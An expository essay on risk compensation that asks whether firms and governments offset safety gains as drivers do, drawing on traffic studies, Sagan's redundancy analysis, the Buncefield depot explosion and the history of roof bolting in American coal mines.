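# Whether organizations and governments offset safety gains as individuals do

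## Risk compensation in individuals, and how to recognise it in an organization

Risk compensation is a change in behaviour that follows a safety improvement and offsets part or all of its benefit. The standard example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that the driver soon learns how quickly the new brakes stop the car and keeps the same relative margin as before, so the brakes alone make nobody safer. In 1949, Smeed accepted that better roads would nearly always tempt people to drive faster, but saw no reason why the extra speed should exactly cancel the benefit. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) quotes both, and the disagreement has never fully ended.

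Nearly all of the evidence concerns individuals, especially drivers. Whether firms, public agencies and states also offset safety gains is harder to establish, because the theory starts from one person who feels a risk and adjusts to it. A driver notices the brakes, chooses the speed and is in the car when it crashes. In an organization, different people fill these roles. When a coal company fits a new kind of roof support, or an AI company adopts a new safety policy, engineers know how well the measure works, managers set the targets, and other people get hurt if it fails. The company can still offset the safety gain, but someone has to do it through a budget, schedule or rule, so saying that "the company felt safer" does not explain how it happened.

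### Peltzman and Wilde

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, padded dashboards, dual brake systems, windshields that are harder to pierce and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers might give up some of this protection to arrive sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman then tested the idea. Using American data from 1947 to 1972, he projected later accident rates from those before the rules. According to Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, he found no effect of the rules on the highway death rate. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and that crashes that damaged only property had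 increased.

Peltzman explained risk compensation in economic terms. Drivers enjoy speed, thrills and inattention, but accept a higher risk of death in exchange. A safer car lowers that risk, so drivers indulge in them more, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls. This offsets some of the safety gain that engineers would expect if driving stayed the same. The model leaves open how much, and drivers may well still end up safer than before. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers had taken somewhat more risk since the rules came in.

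Later studies cast doubt on Peltzman's stronger result, that the rules had saved no lives on balance. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and controlled for factors such as the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside the cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

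The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much bolder claim than Peltzman's. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people choose a target level of risk by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of safe and risky behaviour, and they keep returning to it. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares this to a thermostat. Drivers take more or less care to keep the danger they perceive at their target, much as a thermostat turns the heating up or down to keep a house at the set temperature. A new safety device lowers the accident rate for a while, just as opening a window cools the house for a while, but only a change in the target has a lasting effect. On this view people offset the whole safety gain, and the only safety measures worth having are those that make people want to take less risk.

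Wilde's favourite evidence was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply, then climbed back to their earlier trend as drivers discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The ILO Encyclopaedia adds many smaller observations, such as cars in New South Wales going 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. All this is good evidence that drivers respond to their surroundings, but poor evidence for Wilde's distinctive claim that their response exactly cancels the safety gain.

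Evans thought the theory barely deserved an answer, but he made a strong case against it. Deaths per mile were more than 800 percent higher on American rural arterial roads than on urban interstates, and more than 900 percent higher in the country as a whole in 1921 than in 1988. Wilde claimed that risk stays constant per hour, not per mile, but no conversion between the two comes close to closing gaps that large. Evans also complained that when accident data contradicted the theory, its defenders retreated to claims about what drivers feel, which nobody can check.

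*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation from homeostasis. Homeostasis is the psychological claim that an organism monitors its own sense of danger and tries to hold it steady. Compensation requires only that an action which lowers the real danger leads to another action which raises it. This distinction matters for organizations because a company can compensate whether or not it makes sense to say that a company perceives danger.

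### The offset share

Since the quarrel is mostly about size, it needs a measure. The offset share is one minus the actual reduction in harm divided by the reduction expected if behaviour had not changed:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ expected reduction)

If a hypothetical device is expected to cut accidents from 100 a year to 60 but cuts them only to 80, the actual reduction is 20 instead of 40, and the offset share is 1 − 20/40, or one half. A share of 0 means that the full expected benefit occurred, 1 means that none of it did, and anything above 1 means that harm increased. The share can also fall below 0 if people become more careful than before. Evans reverses the sign and writes the actual safety change as (1 + *f*) times the expected one, so his *f* of −0.5 is an offset share of 0.5.

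The offset share often depends on whether accidents are counted per hour of use or per year. Suppose the device works exactly as promised, but people use the machine a third more, so the 60 accidents become 80. The offset share is 0 measured by accidents per hour of use, and one half measured by accidents per year. Both figures are correct, and they differ because only the second reflects the change in exposure, meaning how much of the hazardous activity people do. The extra use is risk compensation if people use the machine more because it is safer, even though nobody has become careless, but not if they use it more because fuel got cheaper.

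### How much individuals give back

Seat belts are at the low end of the range of offset shares. Evans compared the fall in deaths after belt laws with the fall that belt use and crash physics would predict. The two agreed closely, and he put *f* between −0.1 and 0.2, which is an offset share between −0.2 and 0.1. An experiment he ran with Herman in 1976 found a much larger offset. Drivers in a stationary car had to judge the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming one, and the experimenters could switch the drivers' car between normal and restricted acceleration. The extra power added half a second of safety margin, but the drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset about three quarters of the gain.

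In a 1972 study that Evans describes, Herms followed 400 marked and 400 unmarked pedestrian crossings for five years. Cars hit 177 people on the marked crossings and 31 on the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even allowing for that, pedestrians were hit about twice as often there. They seem to have trusted the painted markings more than drivers' behaviour justified.

These responses follow some patterns. Evans knew of no case in which a change that road users could not see, such as a beam inside a car door, had produced a measurable response. People also react more to measures that prevent crashes, like better brakes, than to measures that make crashes less severe, like airbags, perhaps because drivers feel the brakes every day but think their own death too unlikely to plan for. Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, put the conditions for compensation into an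 index, which Vrolix reports: people compensate when they notice the measure, when it affects them, when they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and when their behaviour is not too tightly controlled.

Racing drivers are an exception. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that the safety changes of those years left the number of driver casualties unchanged, an offset share of about 1. The drivers responded most strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash, a kind of change that ordinary motorists mostly ignore. But death was a real danger for racing drivers. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another race, had died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile.

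The evidence on belts is less settled than Evans suggests. Vrolix collects many studies whose results are consistent with some offsetting. Harvey and Durbin, for example, estimated that after Britain's 1983 belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists, though they did not rule out other causes. If drivers did shift some of the danger to others, the share of the safety gain that was offset depends on whose injuries are counted. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* points out that most economists' tests have found offsetting, but in aggregate data. National totals cannot show whether individual drivers changed their behaviour.

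The reverse problem, in which researchers can measure the behaviour but not the resulting harm, is just as common. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used smartphone location data to show that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. People had certainly compensated, but the study could not establish whether infections rose or fell on balance, so the offset share was unknown.

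Studies usually find that individuals offset only part of a safety gain, often a small part. Full offsets are rare, so claiming one, whether for a driver or a ministry, requires a good deal of evidence.

### What else looks like risk compensation

Risk compensation is only one possible explanation for a measured offset share. Evans disliked the term because it names the observation after a cause that nobody has yet demonstrated. By his reckoning, driver education has an offset share of about 1, because many studies have looked for a benefit and found none. The lessons may simply not work, so this result doesn't show that graduates drive more recklessly.

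The rival explanation that people probably forget most often is that the original estimate was too high. In the invented example, if the device could only ever have prevented 20 accidents, then a fall from 100 to 80 is a complete success and the estimate of 40 was wrong. Such estimates can be wrong for technical reasons. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) reviews studies of a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a car skidding. The studies reported reductions of 38 to 75 percent in the main types of crash the system targets, but the figures varied with the method, and af Wåhlberg and Dorn suspect that some are too high, partly because careful drivers may be more likely to buy the system. A device can also prevent some accidents and cause others. Evans and Gerrish (1996) found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes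 ran into the car in front 32 percent less often but were hit from behind 30 percent more often, most likely because they can stop in a shorter distance than the car following them. That could happen without anyone driving differently.

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss, whether or not the activity has become safer. In the textbook case, a driver with full insurance has less reason to take care, even though his car is no safer, and the insurer cannot watch him. In an organization, moral hazard is hard to distinguish from risk compensation because a firm may install sprinklers and buy more fire insurance in the same year. If it then stores more solvent in the warehouse, no one can tell from the accident figures whether the sprinklers or the insurance led the firm to do so.

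Drift is the gradual loss of safety margins after a run of success, without a safety improvement to trigger it. A plant that has gone ten years without a fire may let its inspections slip whether or not it has installed sprinklers. Timing helps a little to distinguish drift from risk compensation, because drift should have begun before the sprinklers were installed. Comparing the plant with a similar one that never installed sprinklers helps much more.

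### Four questions for an organization

To find risk compensation in an organization, then, takes more than a disappointing accident count. Four questions have to have answers.

1. What reduction in harm did people expect, and where did the figure come from? Without it there is no offset share, only a feeling that things should have gone better.
2. What happened to the harm, both in total and per unit of exposure, and to whom?
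3. Who inside the organization changed what? It may be a worker who takes liberties with new equipment, which is ordinary individual compensation on company time, or a manager who raises a production target because the equipment is there.
4. What rival explanation fits the same facts? Besides moral hazard, drift and a device that does not work, there is the matter of who adopted it. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, deal with this by following Taiwanese drivers who changed cars between 2011 and 2012, so that they compare each driver with himself and not with the sort of person who buys a different car.

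A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s comes closer than most to answering all four. Engineers had estimated that universal anti-lock brakes would reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15 percent. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs that were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes, so the results could not be explained by drivers choosing their own cabs. The cabs with the new brakes had no fewer accidents. Evans thought their accidents were milder, so the brakes still had some benefit, but a later analysis that Vrolix cites found no difference in severity. The drivers with the new brakes went faster, took corners more sharply and held their lanes less accurately.

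The drivers did all of this themselves. For the taxi company to have compensated, someone in the office would also have had to change something, such as allowing less time for each fare or keeping the cabs out on snowy nights when they would once have been sent home.

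## Why an organization might give back more, or less, of a safety gain than a person

An organization could offset more or less of a safety gain than a driver does, because in an organization the benefit and the risk usually fall on different people. There are good arguments on both sides, but many come from researchers who study accidents, which are a poor sample for judging how often organizations keep safety gains.

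### Pressure to use up the margin

The simplest argument for a larger offset is that managers are paid for output but don't bear the risk of injury. If a new machine guard lets a factory run its line faster, the manager gets a bonus for the extra output, while the workers face the added danger from the higher speed.

A manager's indifference to injuries does not by itself lead him to give back a safety gain. Better brakes give a driver a reason to speed up because fear of a crash had been holding him back. A manager who cared nothing about injuries was never holding back to prevent them, so a lower injury rate gives him no new reason to speed up production. He will do so only if the improvement removes something that was actually stopping him, such as a regulator's limit, workers who refused to go faster, or accidents that kept halting production. Most managers do care about injuries to some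 extent, but how they respond to a safety gain still depends heavily on what was limiting output before.

The psychologist James Reason described how organizations use gains in protection to increase production. O'Neill (2013), in *Beyond Ordinary Part 2*, summarizes Reason's explanation of why production usually takes priority. Managers mostly come from the production side. They can see directly whether output is rising, but when protection works, nothing happens, so they have little evidence of it. If orders fall, the firm cuts training and postpones replacing a machine, and a long spell without a serious accident makes both easier to justify. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that the conflict arises because organizations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. An unused safety margin therefore looks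 like waste in this year's budget, even if it will prevent a disaster in twenty years.

Much of this is drift, however. A firm that cuts training because orders are down isn't responding to a safety improvement. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the most useful account of drift. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and they lose control of the process and have an accident if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from excessive effort, and together they push it towards the accident boundary. Nobody has to intend this, because it happens as people try small variations in how they do the job and keep the ones that save money or trouble.

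If a safety improvement moves the accident boundary further out, the pushes are still there, and the work moves into the new space. Rasmussen thought this adaptation would "very likely compensate" for the wider margin. Safety could even get worse if the new system gave people less room to recover after going too far.

Rasmussen's model makes it much more plausible that organizations offset safety gains, because it doesn't require anyone to feel safer. Rasmussen doubted that people keep an abstract quantity called risk at a fixed level, as Wilde's theory requires. He thought they stay near the safety boundary because they respond to how well they can control the work from one moment to the next.

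His evidence that whole organizations offset safety improvements is weaker than his model, because it relies largely on an analogy with drivers. The organizational cases he cites include the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in several parts of the shipping company had each been trying to save money without seeing how their decisions combined. He presents all of these as slow movement towards an accident under pressure to cut costs, and none as beginning with a safety improvement. His examples of people offsetting an improvement come from road traffic, including the study of Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes.

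Competition could lead an organization to give back more of a safety gain than a person would. A driver who keeps his old speed after getting new brakes arrives a few minutes later than he could have, but a haulage firm that keeps its old schedules after every rival has tightened theirs may lose its contracts, even if its managers would have preferred to keep the extra safety. Rasmussen argued that commercial success in a competitive market means working at the fringes of accepted practice.

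### Back-ups that invite heavier use

Many safety improvements are back-ups, and the political scientist Scott Sagan gave an influential account of how these can fail. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warns against simply adding more guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

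An extra component can fail in a way that disables all the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire, and he supposes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the aircraft. If each engine has a small chance *p* of failing on a given flight, an aircraft with one engine crashes with probability *p*. With two engines, the probability is about 0.8*p*, because each has a 0.4*p* chance of destroying the aircraft and both will hardly ever fail separately on the same flight. With three, it is about 1.2*p*, which is higher than with one. The risk rises without any change in behavior, so this is not risk compensation.

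Sagan's other two problems do involve changes in behaviour. In one, which he calls "social shirking", guards or inspectors relax because they know that others are on duty too. He thinks engineers tend to miss this because a mechanical part doesn't change its behaviour in response to having a spare. The other is overcompensation, in which people use the added safety to increase production in dangerous ways. Both fit the definition of risk compensation, although shirking can happen without a decision by any manager.

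His main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. The joint that failed had two O-rings, the second of which was supposed to seal if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, warned about the cold's effect on these seals. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold had made both rings less resilient.

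Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry stressed political pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's own procedures had led careful people to accept growing risks as normal. Sagan objects that neither account explains why nobody insisted on more time. He and Vaughan may disagree less than he suggests, since she also wrote that a "belief in redundancy" became the dominant ideology of the group responsible for the joint.

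The reminder about the second ring is unusually direct evidence that a back-up changed an organization's decision. But the extracts don't cover an earlier period with a single ring, so we can't calculate how much of the safety gain was offset. The managers also overestimated their protection, because one cold night could disable both rings. Their decision therefore reflected this mistake as well as a willingness to use up some of their safety margin.

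In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan favours sharing technology with new nuclear states if it makes their weapons safer without making their forces readier for use. The same distinction should matter in a factory, where people will find it harder to give back the gain from a safety measure that they cannot use to increase output.

### The overfilled tank

An example associated with Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote about industrial accidents, shows how badly a back-up can turn out. The numbers are illustrative.

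An operator fills a tank by hand and fails to stop in time once every five years, which makes 0.2 spills a year. The company then installs an automatic cut-off, which is out of order 2 percent of the time. If the operator goes on watching, the tank overflows only when he misses the level while the cut-off is broken:

0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 spills a year, or one in 250 years

But if the operators stop watching and let the cut-off end every filling, each failure of the cut-off causes a spill. If it fails once every two years, there are 0.5 spills a year. The company expected a reduction of 0.196 and got an increase of 0.3, so the offset share is 1 − (−0.3 ÷ 0.196), or about 2.5.

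The cut-off is equally reliable as a back-up and as the main control. If it fails every two years and staff test it monthly, they find each fault after about two weeks on average. It is then broken for about two weeks in every two years, which could explain a figure of 2 percent. When the cut-off is only a back-up, staff can usually repair it before the fault causes any harm, but once it is the main control, they find out it has broken when the tank overflows.

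Spills can also rise if the operators still watch most fillings. Suppose they fill the tank daily and rely on the cut-off for one filling in ten, chosen at random. When the cut-off breaks, there is about a 70 percent chance that an unwatched filling will come before the next monthly test. That makes roughly 0.35 spills a year, still well above the 0.2 before the company bought the device.

*Overfilling tanks disasters and prevention* describes a similar case. After many years of filling a tank by hand without incident, a plant had a small overflow, which the operator quickly stopped. The plant added an automatic shutdown, and supervisors decided that the operator could do other work while the tank filled. Nobody reviewed the change. When the shutdown failed, no one was in the area, and the spill was larger than the first. The supervisors gave back the safety gain by reassigning the operator's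 time, so this fully counts as compensation by an organization.

The operator in the illustration is about as careful as most. Control Global's *Prevent Tank Farm Overfill Hazards* cites an American company's estimate of one overfill in every 3,300 fillings. For a tank filled once a day, that is about one overfill every nine years.

### Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, on 11 December 2005 appears at first to be a much larger example of the same thing. Tank 912 had a gauge with three alarms and a separate switch above them that should have cut off the flow. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and the switch failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded soon after six. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire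 burned for five days.

The regulators' official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a form of the reliance in Kletz's example. Supervisors used the gauge's alarms to control the filling, and each of the eight had his own method. They sometimes let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm and, when storage space was short, past the "high-high" alarm. The written procedures did not say when this was acceptable.

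But the supervisors relied mainly on the gauge and its alarms, and the regulators do not describe them routinely letting the cut-off switch end a filling. The regulators do say that the faulty gauge and the frequently inoperable switch each made the site more dependent on the other. The depot had also kept using Tank 912 for almost three months in 2004 with an earlier switch that people knew was broken.

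The staff did not have much faith in the equipment either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one of them asked for a back-up switch. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, they suspected that the existing switches would not stop the flow. They distrusted the gauges enough to use an alarm clock, so the gauges had not made them complacent.

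There were many other causes. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in its early days, and much of the increase came when a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. This raised exposure, but the regulators do not suggest that anyone thought new equipment had made the increase safe. Supervisors worked twelve-hour shifts, sometimes totalling 84 hours a week, and could not see the flow rates in two of the three pipelines. The judge who sentenced the companies said that cost cutting was not a major feature of the prosecution's case, and blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

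Buncefield supports Kletz's warning, but it is a poor example of risk compensation. The COMAH Competent Authority found that operators had come to use alarms as everyday controls, but it did not find that a safety improvement had led them to do so. It also gives no figure for how much the alarms or the switch were expected to reduce spills.

### What might hold an organization back

Organizations can also preserve a safety gain in ways a driver can't. They can set written limits on how fast people may work or how full a tank may get, and these limits stay the same when the equipment improves. Changing them takes meetings, and sometimes legislation. Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. Such slow decisions may only delay the offset, in which case a study that ends after two years would miss it.

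Rules also have to affect what people do in practice. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow them to the letter, and that civil servants can disrupt their own offices by working exactly to rule. A written limit should protect a safety margin best when others can easily see violations.

A separate safety department can refuse a change that would pay for itself, because its staff are not responsible for output. How well this works depends on whether anyone checks the actual work. Independent auditors had looked at Buncefield's management systems, but the systems were still deficient and staff did not follow them properly. IChemE describes a board that met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety case it had hired a contractor to write. Rasmussen expected safety departments to lose their separate role as regulators moved from detailed rules to general goals, because ordinary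 managers would then weigh safety alongside their other concerns.

Liability makes the firm pay for some of the harm it causes, so its managers have a reason to keep the safety margin even if they are never in danger themselves. After the Buncefield explosion, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The sentences came more than four years after the explosion. Managers have to weigh such a rare and late penalty against a production target due this month.

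Managers' distance from the hazard may also lead an organization to give back less of a safety gain. Drivers seem not to respond to safety changes they cannot see, and a manager at head office may likewise never notice a better valve. But some safety gains reach him as saved hours or spare capacity, and those are the ones he can most easily give back.

Some organizations seem to keep their back-ups without relaxing. Rasmussen reports field studies of aircraft carriers, where crews reorganized during busy operations so that their functions overlapped heavily, which protected against errors. This would not work if social shirking were inevitable. A 1989 World Bank workshop described such "high reliability organizations" as able to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary, but contrasted them with many industrial and commercial operations that had failed to keep up with their own technology.

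### Groups and targets

Committees make many of an organization's safety decisions, and researchers have studied for more than fifty years whether groups take more risk than individuals. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016) combined 126 results from 33 articles and found an overall shift towards risk. The size of the shift depended on conditions such as culture, the task and whether members knew each other's preferences.

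Single experiments disagree about whether groups take more risk than individuals. In *From individual decisions to team decisions under risk* (2023), 532 Ethiopian farmers each received about two days' income and chose how much to put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or halving. They invested an average of 32 percent when deciding alone and 40 percent in anonymous pairs, where the more cautious partner was more willing to give way. *Risk-taking in social settings* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2013) also found that groups took more risk, particularly when their members mentioned the average payoff. But *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments* found no significant difference on average between individuals and groups of three, although the result varied with the odds.

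These averages are of little use for predicting offsetting, because a committee could always be bolder than its members and still not change its behavior when the equipment improves. Offsetting depends on how strongly a group reacts to a change in risk, and two findings suggest that groups may react more than individuals do. The Ethiopian study cites work by Shupp and Williams in which teams were more cautious than individuals when the risk was high and bolder when it was low. If a safety device turned a high risk into a low one, a group like that would increase its risk-taking more than a person would. *Groups, Group Members and Individuals* found that three people voting without discussion reacted more strongly than individuals to how their last choice had turned out. Being responsible for other people's outcomes also made individuals react more strongly. A board that behaved this way might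 relax too much after a good year. However, none of these experiments tested how a group behaves after its equipment is made safer.

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira looked at research on managers and concluded that they are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets have their attention. If they are right, a board may not respond to being told that new equipment has cut the chance of an explosion from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but it probably would respond to being told that the equipment would allow the plant to meet its quarterly target.

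Whether managers are ahead of or behind their target also matters. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* studied 224 managers in the United States, Canada and Europe. When returns were below target and no loss would be ruinous, 71 percent of them sought risk. Of 75 managers who were then shown possible ruinous losses, 64 percent switched to avoiding risk. The study was about returns, not injuries, but it suggests that a plant behind on its target is most likely to give back a safety gain, unless an accident could destroy the company. A measure that let the company survive such an accident might therefore remove the fear that had kept managers careful.

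### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same organization, so researchers cannot tell them apart by the size of the offset. They differ more in who would cause the offset and when it would appear.

| Mechanism | What a case should show if it is at work |
| --- | --- |
| Managers gain from output and others bear the injury | More offset where pay depends on output and the measure removes a limit on production; harm shifts to workers or outsiders |
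| Budgets treat spare margin as waste | Cuts in staff, training or maintenance soon after the improvement |
| Work moves towards the accident boundary (Rasmussen) | An offset that grows over the years through small changes, with no single decision behind it |
| Competition | One firm uses the gain to work faster or cheaper and its rivals follow; less offset where there are no rivals |
| Back-ups invite reliance (Sagan) | People check less or work in worse conditions, and the back-up becomes the main control |
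| Targets outweigh probabilities (March and Shapira) | More offset in units that are behind target, whatever the engineers estimate the risk to be |
| Fixed rules, safety departments and slow decisions | Little offset until someone changes or stops enforcing the rule, then a sudden one |
| Liability | Less offset for injuries that courts can trace to the firm than for harm that is hard to trace |
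| Managers never feel the risk | No response in the office to measures that leave output and costs unchanged, though workers may still respond |

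## Roof bolts in American coal mines

In the late 1940s, American coal companies began supporting mine roofs with steel bolts instead of wooden posts. Falling rock then killed more coal miners than any other hazard, and the federal Bureau of Mines promoted bolts as a safety measure. Companies adopted them faster than any other change since they first brought machinery into the mines. But in 1960, when more than half of underground coal came from under bolted roofs, a miner's chance of dying in a roof fall reached its highest level since the war.

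The fullest account of this is *The Introduction of Roof Bolting to U.S. Underground Coal Mines (1948-1960)*, by Christopher Mark, a government mining engineer. He argues that mine operators spent only enough on the new supports to keep the danger at a level they already accepted. This is one of the best-supported claims that a whole industry offset a safety gain. Operators certainly cut back on bolts, but this probably explains only a minority of the deaths that the bolts should have prevented.

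### How a bolt holds up a roof

A timber post between the floor and the roof takes the weight once the rock above has begun to fail. A roof bolt is a steel rod, usually three to six feet long, that miners push into a hole in the roof. An anchor grips the rock at the top of the hole, and tightening the bolt squeezes the rock layers together so that they help support themselves. The bolts hang the weaker rock from a strong layer if one is within reach. Otherwise, they have to bind several weak layers into a single beam, which is much harder, especially across a wide tunnel.

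Posts also got in the way of machines. Between 1930 and 1948, the share of underground coal loaded by machine rose from less than a tenth to nearly two thirds. Machines sometimes knocked posts out, which killed 14 miners in 1946. The shuttle cars that carried coal away from where miners dug it needed the full width of the tunnel. To make room for them, companies laid crossbars under the roof and left 15 to 20 feet or more without a post.

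Bolts left the floor completely clear. The Bureau had no power to regulate mines, so it had to persuade operators to use bolts, and it promoted the savings as well as the safety. It said that loading out a working place would take 15 to 50 percent less time, haulage would be faster, and companies could make their rooms wider. The American Mining Congress, a trade body, considered a productivity gain of 10 to 20 percent realistic.

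Some people wanted to keep timber posts alongside bolts. C. C. Conway, the Consolidation Coal engineer who first tried bolts in an Illinois mine in 1947, meant them to supplement the posts, which he called "the miner's barometer". In October 1949, after a death under a bolted roof, Pennsylvania's Secretary of Mines, Richard Maize, forbade operators to use bolts at the face without their standard timbering. His rule would have kept all the protection that bolts added but freed no space for machines. Operators objected, and the state soon let mines replace timber with bolts if they first got a permit.

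### The expected gain

In early use of roof bolts, five mines in southern West Virginia produced more than two million tons of coal with no deaths and four injuries that kept a man off work. Over a similar earlier period with timber supports, they had two deaths and 71 such injuries.

The Tennessee Coal and Iron Division of U.S. Steel ran a larger comparison in its five Alabama mines. Over five years, the mines produced 66 million tons, 19 percent of it under bolted roofs. Roof falls killed 49 miners, only one of them under bolts. If bolts had been no better than timber, about nine of the deaths would have been expected there. The death rate per ton was about eleven times as high in the timbered areas.

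In 1954 the Bureau put the difference at 5½ times, and in 1957 it estimated that more than half of underground soft coal came from beneath bolts. These two figures give a rough forecast. If the death rate under timber is 1 and half of the output moves under bolts, the new rate should be:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 0.59

That is a fall of about 41 percent. By 1961, according to the trade magazine Coal Age, the bolted share had passed 60 percent, which would make the expected fall about 49 percent. In Mining Monthly's *Rock doctor diagnoses roof bolting*, Mark suggested an even higher share, "possibly three quarters" by the late 1950s, but this is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's figure of 69 percent for 1968.

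Roof falls killed miners at a higher rate per hour of work in 1960 than in 1948, so the offset share by that measure was above 1. Annual roof-fall deaths still fell from about 400 in 1948 to about 100 in 1968, partly because three in five mining jobs disappeared between 1948 and 1960. Bolts contributed to the decline in deaths by helping companies mine coal with fewer people, but this did not reduce the risk to the miners who still worked underground.

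The forecast was probably too high. Crews at the Bureau's trial sites installed bolts alongside the usual timber, then took the timber out and watched the roof for months. Few mines can have been so careful once bolting was routine. The Alabama comparison could also overstate the benefit of bolts, because much of the bolted coal must have come from the later years, when other changes may have made the mines safer. *Roof Bolting In Alabama Coal Mines And Iron-Ore Mines*, a Bureau report, describes how bolting grew from experiments in early 1948 to about 53 percent of underground coal output by May 1953.

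Bolts also can't protect miners who go beyond them. A Bureau study in 1951 found that 74 percent of roof-fall deaths happened within 25 feet of the face, and that three quarters of these, or about 55 percent of all roof-fall deaths, happened beyond the last permanent support. If bolts had prevented every death under supported roof and none beyond it, they would have cut roof-fall deaths by 45 percent in the places that had them, and by about 22 percent nationally once half of output was bolted. The true potential was probably somewhat higher, because miners could set bolts within inches of the face, which left less roof unsupported.

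But a smaller forecast cannot explain why the death rate rose. If bolted areas had kept their 5½-fold advantage until 60 percent of coal came from them, the underlying danger of mining would have had to double to keep the overall death rate unchanged. Either the bolts lost much of their advantage, or something else made the mines far more dangerous.

### Fewer and shorter bolts

Leon Kelly, a Bureau engineer in Indiana, had seen the bolts begin to lose their advantage as early as 1950. He told the Illinois Mining Institute about three mines.

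In the first mine, four-foot bolts ran through two feet of weak mudstone into solid limestone. The mudstone gradually thickened to five feet, but the mine went on using four-foot bolts, which no longer reached the limestone. The second mine had a very weak roof and started with four five-foot bolts in each row. When these held, the operator switched to three four-foot bolts, which is 40 percent less steel. About 6 percent of the newly bolted roof then collapsed, and he judged that acceptable. The third operator went from three bolts in a row to two. They usually held the roof long enough for him to finish mining the area, and he saw no reason to pay for more.

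Kelly thought the three cases had a common cause. At first everyone was rather afraid of the bolts and followed the pattern "religiously". When none fell out, people took them for granted, and some operators began telling him that the whole industry was "overbolting". His colleague Edward Thomas, who led the Bureau's bolting campaign, similarly warned in 1951 that the rise in productivity had persuaded many mining men that they could drop the old rules of good practice.

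These cases come close to meeting the requirements for risk compensation by an organization. In the second and third mines, the operator decided to buy less steel because the new equipment had worked. This did not require miners to become careless. The first mine is a weaker example because its operator changed nothing and either did not notice that the rock had changed or did not care. All three cases involve some drift, since the operators' confidence came from a run of success, but the new bolts had created the safety margin that the second and third operators cut.

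Mark generalizes from these cases that the operator's natural tendency was to "adjust the expenditure to achieve an acceptable level of ...", and that competition would push the industry to use the new technology to get the same results as before. This applies Wilde's theory that people maintain a target level of risk to a company's purchasing budget. The theory is more believable for mine operators than for drivers, because an operator can see what each bolt costs and how often the roof falls. But Mark has no company records that show such a target, and Kelly reported no deaths at any of the three mines.

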